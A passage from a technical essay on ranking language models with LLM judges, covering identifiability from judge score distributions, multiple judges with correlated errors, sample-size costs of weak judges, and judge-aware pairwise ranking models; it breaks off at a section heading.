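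Passing the test does not establish constancy either, because a difference in errors may move a candidate along the line rather than off it. Suppose the judge in the example is stricter with one candidate, and passes about 0.63 of its good answers, fails 0.24 and abstains on 0.13. If that candidate's true pass rate is 0.7, it receives each verdict at the same rate as the candidate with a true pass rate of 0.5. The test is also weak when candidates lie close together, as they did on MMLU Pro, where Vossler and colleagues let the judges abstain. They drew the judges there as line segments to illustrate a fitted statistical model that relaxes constancy through random effects.

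When a judge has as many possible verdicts as there are true levels, its score distributions alone can never refute strong constancy, because a perfect judge satisfies strong constancy and could have produced any of them. For example, a perfect judge would give V and W their observed pass rates of 0.62 and 0.655 if those were their true pass rates.

With a second judge, we can test whether the judges' errors are constant across candidates, even if they only give pass or fail. If both judges have constant errors, each judge's pass rate is a linear function of the true pass rate, so if we plot one judge's pass rates against the other's, all the candidates fall on a straight line. The line rises if both judges are better than chance. In Fiedler's test on law, the judge Mistral Large put Gemma 2.5 points ahead of Qwen, while the judge Gemma 4 31B put Qwen 4.0 points ahead of Gemma. With unlimited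 data, this disagreement would prove that at least one judge either had errors that differed between candidates or was worse than chance, but here both intervals included a tie. In biology, both judges wrongly put Qwen ahead, by 12.7 and 11.5 points.

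## What the joint scores of several judges add

A second judge may repeat the first one's mistake. In the biology comparison, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B both put the weaker model ahead by nearly the same margin. But when two judges score the same answers, the evaluator sees how often they agree as well as their pass rates. Each judge's scores taken separately form its *marginal distribution*, and the rates at which each combination of scores occurs form the judges' *joint distribution*. On a rubric with three or more levels, the marginals may not determine the order of the candidates, however many judges there are. If the judges' errors are unrelated, the joint distribution can determine the order and even the true shares.

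Candidates F and G show the difference. G leads if the judge is strict with partly right answers, F leads if it is generous, and either kind of judge gives G the scores 1, 2 and 3 in shares of 0.26, 0.48 and 0.26. Now suppose two judges of the same kind score every answer, and that their errors are unrelated once the true level is given, an assumption known as *conditional independence*. Two strict judges both give a 1 to

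0.16 × 0.8² + 0.60 × 0.2² + 0.24 × 0.05² = 12.7%

of G's answers. For two generous judges, the figure is

0.24 × 0.8² + 0.60 × 0.1² + 0.16 × 0.05² = 16.0%.

Strict judges give many of their 1s to partly right answers, and they seldom agree on which of those deserve a 1. Generous judges give about three-quarters of their 1s to wrong answers, and they usually agree on those. An evaluator who knew that the judges were either all strict or all generous could therefore tell from the agreement rate which candidate is better.

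Theorem 2 of Vossler and colleagues and the statistical model they fit both concern only the marginals. The model's likelihood averages over the possible true scores separately for each judge and then multiplies the results. It therefore treats two judges' scores for one answer as if they belonged to two different answers, and the agreement rate has no effect on the fit.

### Three pass/fail judges

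With pass/fail scores, three judges are enough to recover a candidate's true pass rate π. Let Y be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. Judge j passes bad answers at rate fⱼ and good ones at rate fⱼ + Jⱼ, so its expected verdict given Y is fⱼ + JⱼY. Under conditional independence, the verdicts of different judges are related only through Y.

The evaluator first measures the covariance of each pair of judges, which is the rate at which both pass the same answer minus the product of their pass rates. Since Y has the variance π(1 − π), the covariance of judges j and k is

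cⱼₖ = π(1 − π)JⱼJₖ.

The evaluator then takes each judge's verdict minus its pass rate, multiplies the three differences for each answer, and averages the products. This third central moment is

T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)J₁J₂J₃.

Ameur and colleagues state both formulas and prove that they determine π and every judge's error rates.

Suppose the covariances are c₁₂ = 0.072, c₁₃ = 0.0576 and c₂₃ = 0.048, and the third moment is −0.00576. To solve for π, write v for π(1 − π) and divide T² by the product of the covariances. The Js cancel, which leaves

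T² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / v = 1/v − 4.

The left side is 0.1667, so v = 0.24 and π is either 0.4 or 0.6. If the judges are better than chance, a negative T means more than half of the answers are good, so π = 0.6. The covariances then give the first judge's discrimination, J₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / (v c₂₃) = 0.36, so J₁ = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.5 and 0.4 for the other two judges. If the first judge passes 56% of the answers, its false-pass rate is 0.56 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.20 and its sensitivity is 0.80.

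This calculation uses only one candidate's answers, so it doesn't need strong constancy. The evaluator can repeat it for each candidate, and the judges' error rates can differ between candidates. The judge's pass rates ranked candidates V and W in the wrong order. With three conditionally independent judges, the evaluator would recover the true pass rates, 0.70 for V and 0.65 for W.

The candidate must have both good and bad answers, and no judge may be at chance. The evaluator needs an outside reason to think the judges are better than chance, because label flipping leaves all four moments unchanged. A reason to think this of one judge is enough, since a positive covariance shows that two judges are on the same side of chance. Two judges are too few for a single candidate because they supply only three independent numbers (two pass rates and a covariance) for five unknowns. Three judges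 supply seven numbers for seven unknowns.

The method also needs a lot of data, because the third moment is small. With 1,000 questions, the recovered π in the example would have a standard error of roughly 0.06, too large to separate V from W. With 10,000 questions, it would be about 0.02.

### Two judges, two candidates and any number of levels

With more levels, two judges suffice if they score two candidates and strong constancy holds. Let P(F) be the table of joint rates for candidate F, with the first judge's scores as rows and the second judge's as columns. Write Θ₁ and Θ₂ for the two judges' confusion matrices, and D(F) for the matrix with F's true shares on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Under conditional independence,

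P(F) = Θ₁ D(F) Θ₂ᵀ and P(G) = Θ₁ D(G) Θ₂ᵀ.

Multiplying the first table by the inverse of the second removes the second judge:

P(F) P(G)⁻¹ = Θ₁ D(F) D(G)⁻¹ Θ₁⁻¹.

An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The eigenvectors of the matrix on the right are the first judge's vertices, the columns of Θ₁. The stretching factor for vertex m is F's true share at level m divided by G's. For two strict judges, the vertices (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) have the factors 2.42, 0.33 and 1.72. The evaluator rescales each eigenvector so that its entries add up to one, uses the results as the columns of Θ₁, and computes every candidate's true shares from π = Θ₁⁻¹γ.

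The eigenvectors are unlabeled, so the three vertices could be matched to the three levels in six ways. The monotonicity condition selects one of them, because it requires the judge to give the lowest score less often as the true level rises, and the vertices' probabilities for that score are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.05. So the assumptions in Theorem 2 are not enough to order F and G, but together with conditional independence they determine both true means.

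Both confusion matrices must be invertible, G must have some answers at every level, and the three stretching factors must differ. If two candidates had the same true shares, the matrix would leave every vector unchanged, making every vector an eigenvector. Even when these conditions hold, weak judges make the inversion unstable. The triangles for GPT-4o and Phi-4 covered 8% and 3% of the simplex. If their errors were independent, the determinant of their joint table would be 0.24% of the value for two perfect judges, and small sampling errors could move the recovered vertices far.

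This mathematics was developed for problems other than judging language models. Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated the error rates of several observers, such as doctors recording a patient's history, when nobody knew the true answers. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two medical tests applied to two populations with different disease rates are enough to estimate every error rate, which is the two-level case of the derivation above. Kruskal (1977) found a general condition for three observers. Each observer's matrix has a value k, the largest number such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. If the three values of k add up to at least 2M + 2, the decomposition is unique apart from the labels. For three invertible matrices the sum is 3M, which is enough when there are two or more levels. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) gives a shorter proof.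 Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) restated the theorem for statistical models with hidden classes in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. They also note Kruskal's observation that a single two-way table has no unique decomposition when there are two or more classes.

Vossler and colleagues remark in an appendix that modeling the full joint distribution would not change their identifiability results. The eigenvectors show that this is wrong under conditional independence, which the paper lists among its model's assumptions. The remark would be right if the model allowed any form of dependence between the judges' errors.

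F and G again show why. Suppose two judges make independent errors and both have the second vertex (0.15, 0.70, 0.15), halfway between strict and generous, so that F and G tie. Now suppose we subtract the joint table for wrong answers from the one for complete answers, and add one thirtieth of the result to the table for partly right answers. If we also move an amount equal to one thirtieth of each candidate's partly right share from complete to wrong, all the joint rates that the evaluator sees stay the same, but F is ahead by 0.027. If we instead subtract that thirtieth from the table and move the same amount from wrong to complete, the joint rates again stay the same, but G is ahead by 0.027.

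Each altered judge scores 12.5% of partly right answers as 1. If the judges' errors on these answers were independent, both would score the same answer as 1 in 1.6% of cases, but in the altered table this happens in only 0.1%. Assuming conditional independence therefore rules out the altered judges. Without that assumption, the evaluator has no grounds for preferring one explanation of the scores to the other.

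The same appendix adds that for pass/fail scores, the model gives consistent estimates of both rankings and true shares even if it ignores correlation. The claim about rankings follows from Theorem 1, but the one about true shares can't hold in general, because many combinations of true shares and error rates fit the same pass rates.

### Shared errors look like accuracy

The joint distribution's usefulness therefore depends on whether the judges make unrelated errors. If they don't, the formulas can be badly misleading. An extreme case is to count the verdict of the first judge in the three-judge example three times. This judge passes 56% of the answers, so every covariance is 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.2464 and the third moment is −0.0296. The formulas then return a true pass rate of 0.56 and a J of 1, but the actual values are 0.60 and 0.6. The formulas can't distinguish agreement caused by shared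 mistakes from agreement caused by accuracy, so they return the uncorrected leaderboard as if it were correct.

With exactly three judges, we are unlikely to notice the problem, since seven unknowns can usually fit seven numbers perfectly. A fourth judge allows a partial check. Under conditional independence, c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ are all equal, because each is v²J₁J₂J₃J₄. Unequal products would show that some errors are related, but equal products don't rule this out, since four copies of one judge would also produce them.

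Even judges that aren't copies of one another can make related errors, because the same feature of an answer can make several of them err. In the web-agent data, for example, the judges AER and GPT-4o both missed far more of the long successes than of the short ones. If half of an agent's successes were short and half were long, the two judges' verdicts on all those successes would have a correlation of about 0.35, even if their errors were unrelated among trajectories of the same length. Variation in length therefore makes judges err together on a single agent, as well as making a judge's error rates differ between agents.

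Ameur and colleagues' version of the three-judge result allows for this. The evaluator applies the formulas separately to each kind of trajectory and averages the results, which requires the judges to be independent only within each kind. But the analysis of web-agent judges that they cite still found substantial dependence between judges on trajectories with the same outcome and similar length. The coefficients ranged from 0.41 to 0.70, and one pair of judges shared an underlying model.

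The algebra also doesn't establish what the recovered classes mean. It finds groups of answers within which the judges' scores are unrelated, and calling these groups "good" and "bad" is a further assumption. If every judge rewards confident writing, the groups may be confident and hesitant answers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which models comparisons between pairs of answers, describes the hidden quantity in its model as a preference shared by the judge panel rather than as correctness, and uses truth labels only in evaluation.

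### Asking one judge many times

The easiest way to get several verdicts is to ask the same judge repeatedly, since its output varies between calls. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) tested whether such verdicts are independent. They had seven open-weight models decide whether answers to reasoning questions matched the correct answer, using items that people had already labeled. The models judged each item ten times and with three different prompts, for a total of 52,500 verdicts.

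On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 among items with the same true label. At these correlations, ten verdicts carry as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For N verdicts with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent verdicts is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). This number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is two at a correlation of 0.5, so more calls would add little.

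Zhang and Martinez then fitted a hidden-class model that assumes independence, without using the human labels. It underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark half, with a median shortfall of 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false-pass rate never contained the value calculated from the labels. For most items, the judges gave the same verdict nearly every time, and the hidden-class model counted this consistency as accuracy, as in the example with three copies.

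They also fitted a model with one extra parameter for the correlation. Its intervals for the false-pass rate contained the right value in 90% of settings on the balanced half, though they were about 12 times as wide. The error rates can therefore be identifiable under assumptions other than complete independence. Three verdicts per item are enough if a correlation of this form is known, and five are enough for almost all parameter values if it is unknown. But identifiability does not guarantee accurate estimates from a finite sample. In simulations with 250 items, ten verdicts each and a correlation of 0.75, the new model still underestimated a total error rate of 0.25 by 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the independence model.

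### How often different judges share errors

Using different models as judges ought to help more than repeating one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, mainly on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the three datasets supplied 1,000 items, and the reference label for each item was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

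On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the same formula as for repeated calls, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli simulated nine judges with independent errors, matching the real judges' error rates at each level of human disagreement (low, medium and high). The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

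Kohli found the same dependence among items with the same true label, where the nine judges were equivalent to between 1.85 and 2.40 independent ones. The correlation across all items therefore does not arise merely because some true labels are harder than others, which would not violate conditional independence. Mistakes in the human labels could also make accurate judges appear to err together, but on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the figure rose only to 2.67. Models from different companies were not much more independent than models from the same company, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

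*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each. On 1,133 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench v2, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Randomly reversing up to 10% of the reference labels raised the correlation only to 0.23, so label noise is unlikely to explain it.

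The stronger judges in this study shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Results from the two studies can be set side by side:

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority vote correct |
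|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and open-weight | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The equivalent number of judges does not measure a panel's reliability. The three frontier judges had the lowest number but the most accurate majority. The number can also rise when shared errors get worse. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where a group of judges with a strong position bias already favored the response labeled worse. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the equivalent number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the panel's majority was wrong more often.

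These correlations do not necessarily harm a ranking by pass rates. Under strong constancy, every judge that is better than chance orders the candidates correctly on a pass/fail rubric, even if all the judges make identical mistakes. But shared errors make the ranking look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether the ten judges significantly preferred one side. In one part of RewardBench, they found a significant winner in 79% of the sets when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they counted each pair once.

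Correlated errors do more harm to methods that infer the correct labels by assuming that judges err independently. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene, one such method, labeled 70.7% of items correctly, slightly fewer than majority vote. It did slightly better than majority vote on one of the other two inference datasets, with 89.5% against 88.7%. Both studies show that conditional independence fails for these judges, but neither shows how many places in a ranking would change as a result, because neither used the joint verdicts to rank candidates.

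### Why a larger panel may not help

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that shared errors need not average out, even in a large panel. In their model, each answer has a hidden factor that affects all the judges, such as how hard the answer is to assess. The judges vote independently given the true label and this factor.

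As the panel grows, the share of judges that pass an answer settles at a value that depends on both the factor and whether the answer is good. A share of 40% might mean a bad answer that some judges wrongly pass or a good answer that most wrongly fail. A method that assumes independence treats each additional vote as new evidence, so it gives a nearly certain verdict in either case. The best possible method accounts for how the factor works, and its verdict stays uncertain. If the two methods disagree about some answers, the method that assumes independence keeps a higher error rate than the best method, however many judges join the panel.

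Knowing each judge's correct error rates doesn't prevent such mistakes. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example in which two judges nearly always agree and a third usually differs from them. For one unusual combination of votes, multiplying the correct error rates as if the judges were independent gives a 97% probability that the label is positive, when the true probability is 4%.

Dependence between judges can also carry information. In another of their examples, every judge passes exactly half of the items in each class, so each has a J of zero and its pass rate is the same whatever the mix of classes. But the judges tend to vote together on one class and not on the other. With enough judges, someone who knew which class this was could classify almost every item correctly from the amount of agreement. An evaluator without labels would first have to find that out.

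### Errors that may be related in any way

If we drop independence and put nothing in its place, the joint distribution reveals nothing about a single candidate's true pass rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this in one line. Let p be the observed distribution of the judges' combined verdicts, and suppose that good answers and bad answers both produce exactly this distribution. Then for any true pass rate π,

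(1 − π)p + πp = p,

so every π from 0 to 1 fits the data. In this explanation, all the agreement between judges comes from shared reactions that have nothing to do with quality. The proof doesn't depend on the number of judges or on how often the evaluator asks each one.

Assuming that good answers get at least as many passes as bad ones doesn't help, because the assumption holds even if both get equally many. Requiring strictly more passes helps very little. If every combination of verdicts sometimes occurs, any π strictly between 0 and 1 can still fit the data, with judges that are barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues also show that, in finite samples, a method that sees only the judges' verdicts and always reports an interval must report the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time. This holds for any method whose interval contains the true pass rate at least 95% of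 the time, however the judges' verdicts depend on one another.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because Chen and colleagues consider one set of answers at a time, whereas constancy links the candidates. Theorem 1 also uses only the judges' separate pass rates, so dependence between judges doesn't affect it. But evaluators who use the joint distribution because they doubt constancy need some other restriction. Chen and colleagues get theirs from error rates measured against trusted labels.

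### Allowing a limited amount of dependence

An evaluator can allow the judges' errors to be related up to a stated limit, which is a weaker assumption than full independence but stronger than no restriction at all. Ameur and colleagues do this for three pass/fail judges, using the three pairwise covariances and the third moment of the judges' scores. Their limit, Γ, bounds how far each of these four observed moments may lie from the value that independence would imply at the true parameters. Their *dependence-envelope set* contains every true pass rate for which some allowed combination of judges comes within Γ of all four observed moments.

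In the earlier example, assuming independence gave a true pass rate of exactly 0.60. If shared errors changed each covariance by up to 0.01 and the third moment by up to 0.002, the true pass rate could be anything from about 0.55 to 0.67. These changes are small compared with the dependence in the web-agent example. If 60% of the trajectories were successes, evenly split between short and long, length alone would add about 0.05 to the covariance between AER and GPT-4o.

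Ameur and colleagues tested the method on a simulated candidate with a true success rate of 0.525, for which the judges had a shared source of error. Assuming the judges were independent gave an estimate of 0.502. When Γ equaled the amount of dependence built into the simulation, the method gave a range of 0.413 to 0.597, and when Γ was half that amount, the range was 0.457 to 0.547. Both ranges contained the true rate, but the wider one would leave this candidate unranked against any rival with a true rate between 0.42 and 0.59.

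The three judges' verdicts can't be used to estimate Γ. Three judges with shared errors will often match the independence formulas exactly, for some wrong value of π and some wrong error rates. The misfit is then zero no matter how strong the dependence is, so a good fit is no evidence that Γ is small. Ameur and colleagues therefore require the limit to come from human labels, from separate tests that alter the answers or prompts, or from a range chosen before seeing the results. They rank one candidate above another only if its entire set lies above the other's. If nothing outside the scores justifies a limit, they recommend reporting the independence estimate with a curve that shows how it changes as Γ grows, and certifying no order.

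## What unlimited data settles and what it leaves open

Theorists who study rankings usually start by assuming that each candidate has answered infinitely many questions. Vossler and colleagues do this to remove sampling error, so that any remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the judge. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, had already divided statistical inference into two steps, first from the observations to the distribution behind them, and then from that distribution to the quantities that explain it. For a leaderboard, the evaluator first estimates the judge score distributions γ from a finite set of scores, then tries to infer the true ranking from γ. Koopmans studied the second step separately to find where "inference even from an infinite number of observations is suspect", a passage that *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*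 (2022) quotes.

Opinion polls have the same two problems. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) uses missing answers as its example. Suppose 30% of people refuse to answer a poll and 60% of the others say yes. The true share of people who would say yes is then between 42% and 72%, depending on what the refusers think. A larger poll would measure the 60% more precisely but would not narrow that range.

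### Why a negative result applies to every real benchmark

Finite data can't settle a question that infinite data leaves open. In the earlier example of candidates F and G, G leads if the judge is strict with partly right answers and F leads if it is generous, but both cases produce the same score distributions. Any set of scores, whether it has ten entries or ten million, is therefore equally likely in either case.

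Suppose the judge scores F and G on separate sets of questions, and the evaluator wants a method that picks the wrong leader at most 5% of the time, whether the judge is strict or generous. F would be the wrong pick with a strict judge and G with a generous one. Since the scores are equally likely in both cases, the method can pick each model at most 5% of the time, so it must return no leader at least 90% of the time. To do better, the evaluator needs a stronger assumption or a different kind of data, such as a second judge's scores for the same answers.

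Vossler and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that enough pass/fail scores would reveal the order of the candidates if the judge's errors are constant and it does better than chance. Their result doesn't include the number of scores needed, and no fixed number would always be enough, because two candidates can be arbitrarily close.

### What a weak judge costs

On a pass/fail rubric, a judge shrinks the true gap between two candidates by its discrimination J, but the sampling noise stays about the same. If both pass rates are near 50% and the candidates answer separate questions, the 95% interval for their difference just excludes zero when the number of questions per candidate is about

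n = 1.92 / (J × true gap)².

| True gap | Perfect judge | Judge with J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 190 | 2,100 |
| 0.05 | 770 | 8,500 |
| 0.01 | 19,000 | 213,000 |

These numbers understate how many questions a reliable test needs. The measured gap falls below its expected value about half the time, so with 770 questions a perfect judge would detect a gap of 0.05 only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,570 questions with a perfect judge and 17,400 with the weaker one.

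Giving both candidates the same questions usually helps, because some questions are hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the candidates' true results have a correlation of 0.5, a perfect judge needs only half as many questions as it would with separate sets, about 380 for a gap of 0.05. A weak judge loses most of this advantage. If its errors on the two answers are unrelated, the correlation between its verdicts is only J² × 0.5, or 0.045 for J = 0.3, and it still needs about 8,200 questions. That is 21 times as many as the perfect judge needs, compared with 11 times when the candidates answer separate questions.

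MTBench has 80 questions. If a perfect judge scored two candidates pass/fail on separate sets of that size, the candidates would need to differ by about 16 percentage points for the interval to exclude zero. With J = 0.3, they would need to differ by 52 points. The evaluator can't calculate the required difference in advance, because pass rates don't reveal J. When a comparison shows no clear difference, the candidates may be close or the judge may be weak.

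### Identifiable in theory but hard to measure

With two levels, J is also the determinant of the judge's confusion matrix. If J = 0, the matrix is singular and the judge's scores contain no information about the order. A judge with J = 0.01 is almost as useless in practice, but its matrix is invertible, so the order is identifiable. Econometricians call cases like the second *weak identification*. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* points out that the name is misleading, because the difficulty is one of statistical inference and more data would eventually overcome it.

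How much more data depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Three pass/fail judges with independent errors can reveal a candidate's true pass rate, but the calculation relies on a third moment that is proportional to the product of the three judges' Js. For judges with the same J and a candidate with a true pass rate of 50%, the number of questions needed for a standard error of 0.02 is roughly:

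| Source of the verdicts | Questions |
|---|---|
| True scores | 625 |
| Three judges with J = 0.6 | 3,000 |
| Three judges with J = 0.3 | 210,000 |

When J is halved, this method needs about 70 times as much data, while ranking by pass rates needs only four times as much. Recovering the true rates therefore requires much better judges than recovering the order, even when both are possible in theory.

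With three or more levels, the confusion matrix is nearly singular when the judge's vertices lie close to a line, as they do for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even if an evaluator knew Gemini's merged matrix exactly, its uneven weights would amplify the sampling noise. For a candidate with equal shares of the three levels, estimating the true mean from Gemini's scores would take about nine times as many questions as from true scores. In practice, the evaluator would also have to estimate the matrix, which adds more error.

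### When there are no more questions to ask

"Infinitely many questions" means an endless supply from the same source. That is a reasonable model of requests to a popular chatbot, but many benchmarks are short, fixed lists. *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes Koopmans's view, in which the observer knows whole distributions, from problems about a particular finite group.

*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) goes further and treats sampling as an identification problem. Suppose a company has 10,000 customer requests and a judge passes 60% of a candidate's answers to 500 of them. If we know nothing about how the company chose the 500, the judge's pass rate on all 10,000 could be anything from 3% to 98%, because the other 9,500 verdicts are unknown. If the company chose them at random, a 95% interval would be about 56% to 64%.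 Most of the precision comes from the random choice. A benchmark whose questions someone picked because they were interesting or easy to write lacks this precision, and having many questions doesn't make up for it.

The paper also distinguishes what a given dataset reveals from what some possible dataset could reveal. If the judge scored every answer, the company would learn the judge's pass rate on all 10,000 requests but not the true pass rate, because the judge's errors would still be unknown.

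If an evaluator cares only about the 500 questions themselves, not a wider population, the guarantee for pass/fail rankings becomes approximate. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 80% for every candidate. Among 300 good answers from one candidate, the share the judge passes would typically differ from 80% by about 2.3 percentage points, and a rival's share would differ by some other amount. The judge's errors would no longer cancel exactly, so it could put two close candidates in the wrong order on those questions.

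### Pairwise comparisons and the wrong model

More data can also make a conclusion worse, because the confidence interval can narrow around the wrong value. Suppose two candidates score near 50% and a judge's errors differ slightly between them, giving one an undeserved advantage of one percentage point. With 500 questions each, a nominal 95% interval still contains the right difference (the one a consistent judge would give) about 94% of the time. This *coverage* falls to 83% with 5,000 questions, 48% with 20,000, and 2% with 80,000.

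The same thing happens when judges choose the better of two answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The standard tool for such data is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every candidate a quality score and assumes that the probability of winning depends on the difference between the two scores. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* adds a discrimination parameter aₖ for each judge. The probability that judge k prefers candidate i to candidate j is

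σ(aₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A judge with a large aₖ nearly always prefers the better candidate, and a judge with aₖ near zero chooses almost at random. The ordinary model sets every aₖ to 1.

The data depend only on the products aₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ), so the paper's identifiability theorem does not determine the origin or scale of the scores. The theorem also requires at least two candidates that differ in quality, and the evaluator must assume that every aₖ is positive to rule out label flipping. More comparisons don't remove the need for either assumption.

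The ordinary model ignores the differences between judges, so its estimates stay biased however many comparisons there are. For example, if the verdicts of two judges with discriminations of 0.5 and 2 are pooled equally, a true quality gap of 1 appears as 1.11 and a gap of 3 as 2.28, and no single discrimination fits both. In simulations with 10 to 100 candidates and 5 to 20 judges, the judge-aware model's 95% intervals for the quality scores contained the true scores close to 95% of the time. The ordinary model's intervals contained them too rarely, and even less often as comparisons accumulated.

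The ordinary model can get the scores wrong and still rank the candidates correctly. If every judge compares every pair equally often, the model ranks candidates by their total wins. A better candidate wins more often with every judge that has positive discrimination, so the order is correct with unlimited data. The simulations measured the coverage of scores, and some of the lost coverage may reflect the different scales of the two models. The order is at risk when different judges see different pairs. Suppose candidates with scores of 2 and 1 each face a common rival with a score of 0, but the weaker judge compares only the better candidate with the rival and the sharper judge compares only the worse one. The better candidate wins 73% of the time and the worse one 88%, so the ordinary model puts the worse candidate first. The judge-aware model can correct this only if the pairs seen by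 different judges overlap, and its theorem assumes that every judge has some chance of seeing every pair.

On data from Chatbot Arena, the judge-aware ranking correlated at 0.996 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.970 for the ordinary model. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and second-place Claude v1 scored 0.725, with intervals extending about 0.21 on either side. The data were not enough to determine which was better, even though the model is identifiable.

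Near-random judges cause a similar difficulty. In a separate dataset with 45 candidates, one judge's estimated discrimination was so close to zero that calculating intervals became unstable, so the researchers left that judge out. Adding judges helped when there were plenty of comparisons, but when comparisons were scarce, it could make the ranking less accurate because each judge contributed too few.

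The model identifies the ordering that the judges share. The paper warns that the discrimination parameter does not measure objective correctness. If nine judges reward length and a tenth rewards accuracy, and the two qualities are unrelated among the candidates, the model will tend to learn a ranking by length and treat the tenth judge as noise. Unlimited comparisons would make that ranking more precise.

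### Separating quality from style

An obvious response is to add length, or some other feature of style, to the model and subtract its effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't support this correction. They give each answer a quality θ and a style x, here 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. The judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b with probability

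σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ),

where c is the judge's taste for elaboration and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

Quality and style affect the judge's choices only through the sum θ + cx. Suppose a terse answer has a quality of 1.0, an elaborate one has a quality of 0.6, and c is 0.8. The sums are 1.0 and 1.4, so without position bias the judge prefers the elaborate answer 60% of the time. A judge with no taste for elaboration would do the same if the elaborate answer had a quality of 1.4. Adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged, so a method that reports a single value for c must get it from a prior assumption. By contrast, the comparisons identify the position bias κ, because the evaluator can show the judge the same two answers in both orders.

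Xu and colleagues checked this on real verdicts from four open-weight judges. They fixed c at different values, refitted all the other parameters each time, and recorded how much the log-likelihood changed. If the data contained any information about c, some values would fit worse than others. The researchers wrote each answer in a terse and an elaborate version, and increased the number of answers from 8 to 40, which raised the number of comparisons 26-fold:

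| Answers, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 240 | 870 | 2,450 | 6,320 |
| Change if each version has its own quality | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Change if both versions share one quality | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

When each version had its own quality, every value of c fit equally well in all 48 sets of answers. The same verdicts became informative about c when the model gave both versions the same quality. Even with eight answers, the log-likelihood changed by 10.8, so the worst value of c tested made the verdicts about 49,000 times less probable than the best.

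Showing the judge the same content in two styles works because quality cancels in the comparison. Ignoring position bias, if the judge prefers the elaborate version 73% of the time, then c is about 1. The two versions must be equally good, which Xu and colleagues ensured by adding clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. If the extra words helped the reader, the estimate of bias would include that improvement.

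Their experiments ranked individual answers, each with one fixed style. A language model's style varies from answer to answer. Estimating c from ordinary data by comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones again requires assuming that the longer answers are no better, and a model may well write more on the questions it answers better.

The size of the problem depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges on sets of 30 answers, five of which were fully correct. Five fairly competent judges favored elaboration, and a ranking that ignored this bias found only 50% to 80% of the fully correct answers, even with every possible comparison. For nine judges with little or no such bias, including several frontier models, the uncorrected ranking found 86% to 100% of them, and it found all of them for seven of the nine. However, each frontier model was tested on only one to three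 sets. The uncorrected ranking can be right even when the statistical model is unidentifiable, but an evaluator can't tell from the comparisons alone when this is the case.

### Finding the worst of three

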